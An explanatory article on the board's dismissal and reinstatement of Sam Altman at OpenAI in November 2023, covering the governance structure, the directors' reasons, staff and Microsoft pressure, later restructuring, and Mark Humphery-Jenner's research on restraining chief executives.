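# Mark Humphery-Jenner on Sam Altman's removal and return at OpenAI in November 2023

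## The commentary, its author and the events it discusses

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence developer behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had co-founded the organisation in 2015. Investors objected, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. The episode interested people who study corporate boards because OpenAI had an unusual legal structure. A charity controlled a business that had taken billions of dollars from investors, and the charity's directors were not accountable to shareholders.

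Mark Humphery-Jenner, a finance academic at UNSW Sydney, reportedly wrote one of the resulting commentaries for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. About a dozen web searches failed to find the article, so its title, date, main claim and any co-authors or republications remain unknown, and there is no basis for crediting Humphery-Jenner with an opinion about OpenAI in particular. UNSW's list of Humphery-Jenner's media articles has two pieces for The Conversation from 2023, one on falling wages and one on the collapse of the grocery-delivery start-up MilkRun, but none on OpenAI. The university labels the list "select", so the omission is only weak evidence that the article doesn't exist.

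Humphery-Jenner's commentary could be confused with other articles on Altman's dismissal. His UNSW colleague Toby Walsh wrote *Who is OpenAI's Sam Altman, and why does it matter* for The Conversation, and it also ran in BusinessThink, the UNSW business magazine that carries many of Humphery-Jenner's own columns. The University of Sydney (2023) ran an article by Joanne Gray on 22 November, and Digital Planet, a Tufts University site, has one by a management scholar.

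### Humphery-Jenner's field

Humphery-Jenner is an associate professor in the School of Banking and Finance at UNSW's business school. The UNSW staff profile, *Associate Professor Mark Humphery-Jenner*, lists three doctorates, two American master's degrees and first-class degrees in law and commerce. It also lists work in investment banking and consulting for hedge funds. Startup Daily's contributor biography, *Mark Humphery-Jenner*, gives the main research interests as corporate governance (how boards, executives and owners divide power over a company) and the overlap of law and finance.

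Much of Humphery-Jenner's research concerns chief executives and how to restrain them. One paper listed by UNSW examines whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that tightened company oversight after the Enron scandal, reined in overconfident chief executives. Another is about the value that managers destroy by buying other companies when shareholders cannot easily remove them. A third treats takeover defences as a source of innovation, which suggests that Humphery-Jenner does not always side with shareholders.

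The columns cover similar topics. In 2017 Humphery-Jenner warned investors off Snapchat's dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than outside investors. BusinessThink's *Mark Humphery-Jenner*, an index of the magazine pieces, lists one on why Meta's shareholders can do little about Mark Zuckerberg and another on succession, whose summary warns of enormous costs when a company forces the handover of power. The succession piece and a 2018 newspaper column, *Think twice before forcing change at the top of a company*, are the closest in subject to Altman's removal and return, though both were published years earlier.

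This is a corporate governance view, which bears on who may dismiss a chief executive and with what consequences. Whether OpenAI's models were dangerous is a technical question about AI safety, a field in which Humphery-Jenner lists no expertise. The published work also mostly concerns companies with shareholders, so it needs some care when applied to a dismissal by a body that had no shareholders.

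### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt charity and in 2019 added a company that could take investors' money, according to NEDonBoard, a British professional body for board members. The board of the charity, OpenAI, Inc., governed the whole organisation, including its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global.

"Capped-profit" means that investors could earn a return only up to a limit. Beatson (2023) explains in *Initial lessons from the OpenAI saga* that anything above the limit went to the nonprofit parent. Under a hypothetical limit of ten times the original stake, an investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $10 million. If that investor's share of the profits came to $15 million, the other $5 million would go to the nonprofit.

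The directors' legal duties followed the same order of priority. A director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for a particular beneficiary. In an ordinary company, this roughly means acting for the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's directors had to serve the charity's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. NEDonBoard quotes OpenAI: "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

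Raconteur reports that the board had six directors. NEDonBoard describes it as majority independent at the time of the dismissal, which slightly overstates its independence. Three of the six directors, Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, so outsiders had a majority only after Altman was removed.

Microsoft, the largest investor, had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, owned 49 percent of the subsidiary. This stake gave it a claim on capped profits but, as Fortune (2023) reported, no seat on the board, whereas in most companies a holding of that size would bring strong influence over the choice of directors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did.

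Microsoft had found this arrangement attractive only a week earlier. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris on 10 November whether a non-profit or a company "entirely controlled by one human being" deserved more confidence as a supplier of technology. The quoted phrase was a dig at Zuckerberg's Meta.

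Altman's position was nearly the opposite of Zuckerberg's. Gray compares OpenAI with Google, where the share structure gave the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, long-term control and the financial benefit of ownership. Altman had a seat on OpenAI's board but no equity in the subsidiary, so he had no block of votes to protect him when the other directors turned against him. Humphery-Jenner's columns on Snapchat and Meta discuss founders whom shareholders cannot remove, whereas OpenAI's shareholders could not, at least on paper, stop the board from removing the founder.

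### The sequence of events

These dates come mainly from Raconteur's day-by-day account and, for the last two entries, from Metz (2023).

- **17 November:** The board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman loses the post of board chair and resigns from the company.
- **18 November:** Investors, among them Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital, press for Altman's return.
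- **19 November:** Sutskever says that Altman will not be coming back. The board replaces Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.
- **20 November:** Microsoft announces jobs for Altman and Brockman at the head of a new AI research team.
- **21 November:** OpenAI announces an agreement in principle to reinstate Altman and replace the board.
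- **29 November:** Altman formally returns as chief executive, under a new board.

Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, held the job for a few days. By Metz's account, she moved to rehire Altman just after the board had dismissed him, and the board soon replaced her. By then employees were signing the staff letter, in which they threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Most of the roughly 770 employees would sign it.

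The eight days between the agreement and the formal return also matter for dating any commentary. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay on from the previous board. Windows Central's *Strange Sam Altman saga concludes with Altman back as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports that Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat, which let it attend board meetings. An article from 22 or 23 November could not have taken that seat into account.

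Commentary became outdated quickly that week. Walsh wrote that the talks about bringing Altman back had failed, but the article's first sentence includes the words "and just rehired" in brackets, apparently added late.

The largest gap in public knowledge was why the board had dismissed Altman. Capital Brief's *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI* argued that the public deserved an explanation because Altman had come out of the affair stronger. Beatson, writing for New Zealand's Institute of Directors on 1 December, warned readers that the word "reportedly" would come up a lot, since the board had said so little. A governance scholar could use public information to examine who had the right to dismiss Altman and to whom the directors owed their duties, but could do little more than guess whether they had good grounds.

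Fuller accounts appeared months later. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and that Altman rejoined the board. In May, the former director Helen Toner gave a long interview about Altman's dealings with the board. Fortune (2024) highlighted her claim that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The journalist Keach Hagey later published a book, and DeepLearning.AI summarized an excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. According to that summary, Murati had told directors of doubts about Altman's leadership before the vote and had joined Toner and Sutskever in documenting his actions.

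## The board's power to dismiss Altman and how it used it

### The vote

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting, if they consented in writing. The board also appointed the chief executive, so the same majority could end both of Altman's roles. The board had six directors, so a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for the removal, so it needed the votes of all four other directors. They were Sutskever, the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at a research centre on security and emerging technology.

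The three outsiders could not have acted without Sutskever, because three votes out of six is not a majority. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board during 2023. If they had still been directors, the board would have had nine members, and the same four people would have needed a fifth vote.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* dates the vote to 16 November, the day before the announcement. Altman heard the news on a video call five to ten minutes before the removal took effect. Sutskever told Brockman on a separate call within the next half hour. Microsoft had a minute's notice and no time to object.

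The dismissal had no votes to spare, so it depended on Sutskever. He first defended it as necessary to protect OpenAI's mission, according to Digital Planet, but soon wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it and signed the staff letter. His reversal left three directors in favour, one fewer than the dismissal had needed.

Sutskever's reversal did not legally undo anything, though. Altman and Brockman no longer had seats, so the board had shrunk to four members, and three was still a majority. Under the voting rules, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have kept refusing to take Altman back, but they had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI.

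### Whom the directors served

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. OpenAI's board governed a charity, which has no owners who could vote to replace its directors. Microsoft and the other investors held stakes in the charity's subsidiary, which gave them no vote on who governed the parent. Metz notes that OpenAI drew criticism for a structure that let the board remove the chief executive without consulting the largest investors.

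That was the purpose of the structure, and at least one director had joined with it in mind. McCauley testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that she described the OpenAI she joined in 2018 as "structured to resist pressure from investors".

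At the same trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the executives without managing the organisation themselves, and one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If they decide that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, dismissal is appropriate.

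Schizer charged $1,500 an hour as an expert witness for Musk's side and estimated his total fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000. These fees are a reason for caution about his criticisms of OpenAI, which also assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. They matter less for his general description of directors' duties, which is fairly standard. Microsoft's lawyer attacked his lack of knowledge about AI and the value of OpenAI's technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

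The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, and a fall in the value of Microsoft's stake would not by itself have put them in breach of their duty. But if the dismissal had caused all of OpenAI's staff to leave, the directors would have had to explain how that helped the mission, which is harder than explaining why they had disappointed investors.

### The reasons for the dismissal

The main reason the board gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Foley & Lardner, 2024). The board said this had hindered the directors in their work and that they had lost confidence in his leadership, but its statement included no examples. Two months later Foley & Lardner, an American law firm, still described the reasons for the clash as "speculative and vague".

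A lack of candour is a serious charge because outside directors rely on executives for most of what they know. A chief executive who misleads them can make oversight impossible, even if every decision he hides turns out to be harmless. Schizer made a similar point when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to suppose that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model proved to be safe.

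Toner did not give the first detailed account of the evidence for the charge until May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts the size of the fund at $175 million and reports Altman's answer that he did not benefit from it. Toner also said two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" and provided supporting screenshots.

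Toner told her interviewer that the board had waited so long because Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, Fortune reports. If she is right, no single incident would have looked like grounds for dismissal, and the board's case depended on the pattern. That would also have made the case hard to explain in a press release.

In a deposition for the lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* includes the memo's opening charge, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever agreed that this had been his view at the time, and said that D'Angelo, or perhaps all three outside directors, had asked him to collect the screenshots. He had been thinking about Altman's leadership for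 about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This makes it hard to see the dismissal as a sudden panic over one event.

McCauley's deposition fits the memo. She sorted the board's concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, and described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. The board was also hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty.

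Mira Murati, who was not a director, gave similar evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her complaint that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. She said he had at times been deceptive with her and others.

These witnesses are not independent of each other. Three voted for the dismissal and so had a decision to defend, and Murati had helped gather the material. But they had different jobs and gave much the same account under oath. Sutskever and Murati had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return, so neither had an obvious reason to flatter the old board. The Mendocino Voice reports that when Molo put the testimony of all four to Altman, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it.

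Musk lost the case. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict is weak evidence of whether the directors were right about Altman, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's turn towards profit and the court did not have to decide whether the board should have dismissed Altman in 2023.

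The closest thing to an official judgement is the March 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale. Altman had agreed to an investigation as part of the deal for his return. The "loss of trust" that Gerut reported broadly supports the board's original statement, since directors who think a chief executive is misleading them will stop trusting him. But the review also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

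The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal clears him only of conduct so serious that the board had no choice but to dismiss him. Most dismissals of chief executives fall well short of that standard, and a board can reasonably dismiss someone it no longer trusts without first proving that it has to. The finding therefore leaves open whether the directors made a sensible choice. It is also difficult to check. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that no written report of the investigation ever came out, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed that.

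The directors' case looks much stronger now than it did in November 2023. They had written evidence, senior colleagues had brought them complaints, and their stated reason matches what they later said under oath. The public evidence doesn't settle whether this justified dismissing Altman without first trying a warning or tighter controls, so that remains a matter of judgement.

### How the board carried it out

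The board did much worse at carrying out its decision. It had dozens of pages of complaints and supporting screenshots, but it told the public almost nothing about them and told its own managers little more. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives said the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Even Murati, who had supplied some of the evidence, found the board's silence unacceptable.

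The directors may have had decent reasons for their silence, such as protecting Murati and Sutskever, whose names appeared throughout the complaints, or avoiding a defamation suit. But their silence left other people free to explain the dismissal. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

Keeping the plan secret involved a similar trade-off. Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he sent his memo only to the independent directors because they were the ones he was having the discussions with. The motion had exactly four votes available, so if the plan had leaked, Altman could have defeated it by persuading one director to change sides. But secrecy also prevented the board from sounding out the staff, reassuring Microsoft, or properly testing whether its chosen successor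 would stand by the decision.

Murati was soon trying to bring Altman back, and she kept in contact with him while he was out. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange shown to the jury in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The board then looked for someone else to run OpenAI. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned the job down. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, refused to discuss a deal that might have merged the two companies. Emmett Shear took the job on Sunday, two days after the dismissal. The board would probably not have needed to approach so many people in one weekend if it had spent weeks preparing for the succession.

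The directors also faced pressure from inside the company. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports Toner's claim that a company lawyer tried to pressure her with what she saw as an intimidation tactic. Her claim makes the board's difficulties easier to understand, but a board that dismisses a popular chief executive should expect resistance and have its own legal advice ready.

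Digital Planet's management scholar asks whether the board met its duty of care, the obligation to make decisions attentively and on good information. His example is the release of ChatGPT, where he thinks directors could reasonably ask whether the company had put in enough safeguards. The directors seem to have considered carefully whether to dismiss Altman, but to have given very little thought to what would happen the next day.

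### Was the power worth having?

Joanne Gray, a lecturer in digital cultures, defended the board's power in the article that the University of Sydney republished. She argued that society should place less blind faith in technology leaders and insist on more public oversight of them. From that point of view, it would be good to have more structures like OpenAI's odd one, because it gave people with no financial interest the right to remove the person in charge.

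Her argument concerns the power itself, so it does not depend on whether the directors used it well. Its weakness is the step from public oversight to OpenAI's board. The public had not chosen these directors, could not replace them, and did not get a proper explanation from them. The directors were accountable to almost nobody, although they had the advantage of being less exposed to the profit motive than an ordinary board.

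Evan Epstein, who directs a centre for business law at UC Law San Francisco, was among the critics with a more practical objection to the board's performance. He told Fortune (2023) that people in Silicon Valley tend not to focus on governance and that "bad governance can destroy a company." If a board can't dismiss the chief executive without putting the organisation at risk, its power is a weak check, and a failed attempt may weaken it further. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

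Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, supported the board's decision but conceded many faults in its conduct. She saw its defeat as proof that profit beats ethics in AI. She was writing ten days after the dismissal, before the memo or any of the testimony was public, so she was more confident in the decision than the available evidence justified, though later evidence has tended to support her. Her explanation for the defeat is less convincing. The financial pressure was real, but the board had also given its supporters almost nothing to defend it with, and nobody can say how a better-prepared dismissal would have gone.

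Toner and McCauley, two of the board members who had held the power to dismiss Altman, came to doubt that it was enough. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not keep the company aligned with the public good without proper regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Their position is closer to Gray's call for public oversight than to her defence of the board.

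### Humphery-Jenner on restraining chief executives

Humphery-Jenner's academic work gives some general support for a strong, independent board. In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, a study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) start from the view that some overconfidence in a chief executive benefits shareholders, but a lot of it can harm them. They argue that independent directors limit this harm by imposing controls and offering a different point of view.

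To test this, they compared chief executives' behaviour before and after the Act and the stock exchange rules that came in at about the same time, treating these outside changes as a natural experiment. After the reforms, overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk, paid higher dividends and made acquisitions that turned out better. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, an earlier draft (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014), also reports improvements in operating performance and market value. Later accounting research suggests that some of the operating improvement came from managers making their reported earnings look better, so the true benefit may be smaller.

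*Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, is more relevant to the complaint about candour. They found that companies with overconfident executives were more likely to be sued by groups of shareholders, and such lawsuits often follow reckless or misleading disclosures. Better governance reduced the risk. The executives appeared to moderate their behaviour after a lawsuit, which suggests that outside discipline can sometimes work without a dismissal.

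None of this research is about OpenAI, and Altman does not fit it well. Researchers commonly identify chief executives as overconfident if they hold on to stock options that they could profitably cash in. Altman had no equity in OpenAI, so researchers could not apply that test to him. The studies also measure success largely by what shareholders gain, whereas OpenAI's directors were supposed to put the mission first.

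The point about independence applies better to OpenAI. The stock exchange reforms required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but OpenAI, as a charity, had no such requirement. Only half of its directors were independent before the dismissal. With one more independent director, the board would have had seven members, and the four independent directors could have outvoted the three insiders. They would not have needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman, and they might have found it easier to impose limits on Altman earlier.

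Humphery-Jenner's columns for general readers are more cautious about removal and warn about forced handovers. That caution is compatible with the research, which concerns boards that restrain a chief executive who stays in the job. OpenAI's directors accepted Altman's explanations for years, then dismissed him within a day of the vote, with no settled successor. A forced handover is likely to be most damaging in those conditions.

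## How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision, and what that showed about control

Three of OpenAI's directors still had the votes to keep Altman out, but they let him return because refusing looked likely to leave them in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Formal and practical control, which usually go together, were held by different parties. Formal control is the legal right to appoint and dismiss directors and executives, while practical control is the ability to decide what happens, whoever holds that right.

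### From the dismissal to the staff letter

Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft at first said only that it remained committed to the partnership, but by Saturday it and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. Some engineers were already threatening to resign, and three senior researchers had left on Friday. The directors reportedly agreed in principle on Saturday to step down and reinstate Altman, but then let the deadline pass.

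On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Nadella was hardly neutral, since Microsoft was seeking a board seat. Murati and two other executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, were pushing for a new board. The talks failed and the directors appointed Shear. Dozens of employees then announced they were leaving, and Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman.

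On Monday, staff threatened in a letter to join Altman at Microsoft. More than 500 employees had signed by that morning, according to Fortune, and one later count put the total at 745 out of about 770, or 97 percent. On Tuesday the board agreed to terms.

A mass departure would have forced OpenAI to recruit replacements and could also have deprived it of critical knowledge. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, count that possible loss among the risks the board took. The directors would have kept the company's name, contracts and existing models, but few of the people who knew how to build new ones.

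### Why so many employees signed

Altman was popular with the staff, and many were probably angry that nobody would tell them why he had been removed. They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been in talks to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in The Week's *Inside Sam Altman's 'extraordinary firing' from OpenAI*. Skeet points out that the pending sale would have let employees sell their shares. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees can hold valuable stock for years without being able to turn it into cash.

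The dismissal put the sale at risk, but the sale went ahead after Altman's return. OpenAI later completed a deal that valued the company at about $80 billion.

This gave employees a good reason to want Altman back but a much weaker reason to leave. If they had all resigned, the shares they hoped to sell would have lost most of their value, and Microsoft would have had to compensate them. The best outcome for a typical shareholding employee was for the threat to work without anyone resigning. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many people would have moved to Microsoft.

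Social pressure may also have increased the number of signatures. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, signing carried little risk, while refusing could be awkward if Altman came back.

The directors didn't have to believe that all 745 would leave, though, because losing half of them, or just the most senior researchers, would have been bad enough. Charan, in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, describes the outcome as employees claiming power against a board and winning. That fairly describes the letter's effect, as long as "employees" includes people who were also part-owners waiting for a sale.

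### Microsoft's offer and its leverage

Microsoft made the threat easier to believe. Nadella offered a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one, according to Fortune (2023). Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI salaries, and the AI developers Cohere and Adept were also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

Unlike the other companies, Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's existing technology, which Fortune (2023) mentions in its account of how Microsoft helped drive Altman's return. Researchers who moved to Microsoft could therefore, at least in principle, have continued their work, whereas at Salesforce they would have had to start again with different models. Microsoft had also made part of its investment as computing credits, and OpenAI needed computing power to train large models.

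But Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* describes Microsoft as a customer as well as an investor, because it had built OpenAI's technology into its own products. Cutting OpenAI off would have damaged those products. Microsoft's share price fell nearly 3 percent after the dismissal, then rose more than 2 percent to a record after Microsoft hired Altman.

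Hiring all of OpenAI's staff would have been expensive for Microsoft and could have drawn the attention of competition authorities. In the article republished by the University of Sydney, Gray expected Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, to pay close attention if Microsoft poached OpenAI's main talent.

Nadella said in a television interview on Monday that he was "open to both options", whether the staff stayed at OpenAI or came to Microsoft. People familiar with the negotiations called the hiring announcement a "holding pattern", and it seems to have been at least as much a bargaining move as a plan. But the directors could not safely treat it as a bluff, because Microsoft had the money to go through with it.

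### Whether either pressure would have been enough alone

The order of events suggests that investors alone could not have forced the reversal. Microsoft and other investors had pressed for Altman's return since Saturday, but on Sunday night the directors appointed somebody else. The directors gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to resign. The reported agreement on Saturday is some evidence against this, since it came before the staff's letter, but engineers were already threatening to resign by then.

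The staff might have forced the reversal without Microsoft. Altman was reportedly planning a new company with Brockman, and prominent investors, including Vinod Khosla and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, had expressed interest in backing it. But a new company would have needed months to obtain computing power and rebuild the models, and it could hardly have hired 700 people within a week. Some of them would have stayed at OpenAI or gone to competitors. The loss of staff would still have been a disaster for OpenAI, but a slower and less certain one, and the directors might have risked it.

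The staff's threat was probably necessary, and Microsoft's offer probably made it work within two days. Both are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and the evidence can't do much to test them.

### The terms of Altman's return

Altman did not get everything he asked for. He had repeatedly insisted that every director who voted for his removal should resign, but D'Angelo stayed. He had also reportedly wanted the board to absolve him of wrongdoing, but he accepted an investigation instead. Neither he nor Brockman got their board seats back.

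Microsoft gained less influence than many people expected. On 22 November Fortune (2023) predicted that it would have much more influence over OpenAI's decisions, and cited a report that both Microsoft and Altman wanted seats on a larger board. Goswami and Capoot, in *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, also reported negotiations over representation for Microsoft. A week later The Decoder reported that OpenAI would deny seats to its major investors, including Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. Microsoft got only a non-voting observer seat.

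These concessions suggest that the old directors still had some power. A quick and lawful settlement required their signatures, and they used that to get an investigation and a board without Altman.

But the investors had more influence than the board's membership suggests. Over the weekend they had drawn up a list of possible directors in case the board stepped down. It reportedly included Bret Taylor, who became the new chair. Nadella had told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", according to Fortune, and wanted changes to OpenAI's governance. A board led by someone acceptable to investors made another surprise less likely, even though Microsoft had no vote.

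### Competing accounts of who was in control

The philosopher Toby Ord thought that the board could not in fact dismiss Altman. *OpenAI reinstalls Sam Altman as chief executive* (Hinks, 2023) quotes a Reuters columnist with a similar view, that OpenAI's "kill switch doesn't work". Supporters of OpenAI's structure had hoped that a board with no duty to investors could stop the company if it went wrong. The board did remove Altman, but could not keep him out for more than five days, so its power to dismiss him was of little use in an emergency.

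The events support the conclusion that these directors could not keep Altman out without the consent of a large part of the staff, but they do not prove that every board would have failed. A better-prepared board, with published evidence and a willing successor, might have faced no staff letter.

Others thought the investors had control. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wrote on the Sunday that he felt "sick to his stomach" at their effort to reinstate Altman (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*). Fortune's article on the risk of a brain drain went further and described OpenAI as coming under Microsoft's "de-facto control". That was too strong, because de facto control would normally let Microsoft choose the directors or at least get itself a vote. Microsoft could do neither, though it could make one of the board's options very damaging.

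Chatham House (2023) argued on 21 November, before the outcome was known, that a small group of people controlled how AI is governed. Its argument still holds up quite well now that the outcome is known. Four directors, some executives, a few investors and the staff of one company settled the matter, and no government or member of the public had any say. But the argument explains who was left out better than it explains why one group of insiders beat another.

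The writer Zvi Mowshowitz saw the affair as a fight over control of the board, and the negotiations fit that account because they were largely about who would sit on it. The chief executive's job mattered a great deal to the staff, but whoever controlled the board could also decide the next dispute. On this reading, the November settlement was closer to a draw than it looked. Altman got his job back and three of his opponents lost their seats, but he did not get to pick a board of loyalists.

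### The board and its owners since 2023

The draw did not last long, as Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Murati and all but one of the directors who had voted to remove him later left OpenAI, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

The enlarged board of March 2024 could formally dismiss Altman more easily than the old one. It had seven members, so under the old majority rule a removal would still have taken four votes. In 2023 that had required every director except Altman and Brockman, but now four of the six directors besides Altman would have been enough. He was still probably safer than before, because all six knew what had happened after the previous board removed him.

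Microsoft's formal position weakened. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States began looking at its relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Giving up the seat would be odd if Microsoft had really taken control of OpenAI in November 2023.

Altman then tried to separate the business from the charity that had dismissed him. Axios judged in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that the revised plan of May 2025 got him only partway there. OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. A staff letter or a job offer from Microsoft could not remove that obstacle, and formal control was much more durable when public officials had the power to enforce it.

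In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh. The change removed the cap on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received the right to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time. According to recent figures for 2026, the foundation holds 22.5 percent of the company, Microsoft holds 23.3 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 54.2 percent.

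Formal control therefore still lies with a charity's board, as it did in 2023. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. When the company converted, mostly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so overruling the company's board would have required most of the foundation's directors to overrule a board they also sat on.

Some later appointments suggest that the board has become more independent. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted only loyalists would not have chosen someone who says that in public. However, one safety expert can't dismiss a chief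 executive, and nobody has tried to dismiss Altman since 2023.

The staff still have some practical power. In October 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported on another internal confrontation, drawing on leaked Slack messages. The president is Brockman, whom the staff letter had helped to bring back, so employees were evidently willing to oppose leaders they had once supported against the board.

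### Humphery-Jenner on votes and control

In a 2017 article on Snapchat for The Conversation, Humphery-Jenner discussed a similar gap between owning a company and controlling it. Snapchat's parent company was about to go public, apparently without giving ordinary shareholders a vote. He used Facebook to explain the usual version of this arrangement, where Mark Zuckerberg owned about 15 percent of the shares, many of which carried ten votes each.

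Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 15, each with ten votes, and the other 85 have one vote each. The founder then has 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64 percent, and can win any ordinary vote even if all the other shareholders vote against them.

Humphery-Jenner objects that such shares "entrench" the chief executive and the dominant shareholders, who can vote down a takeover meant to remove a poor manager. Large investors also lose their means of applying pressure. He concedes that some protection from takeovers could help technology companies that are hard to value, by letting managers concentrate on the long term. But he argues that the disadvantages are greater, citing research on worse acquisitions and a 2016 study in which companies with several share classes generally paid their chief executives more and produced lower returns.

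That research is better evidence than the article's examples. Humphery-Jenner warns against cherry-picking individual companies, but then cites Zynga's troubles and the rise in Yelp's shares after it gave up its dual-class structure, both of which could have had other causes.

OpenAI now separates ownership from control more sharply than Facebook did. The foundation owns less than a quarter of the company but appoints the whole board, so the investors who own the rest cannot replace any director. By the reasoning of the Snapchat article, that should worry them. The main difference from Facebook is that a charity with a public mission holds the votes, and Altman cannot use them as his own. He would gain Zuckerberg's kind of protection only if the foundation's directors reliably sided with him.

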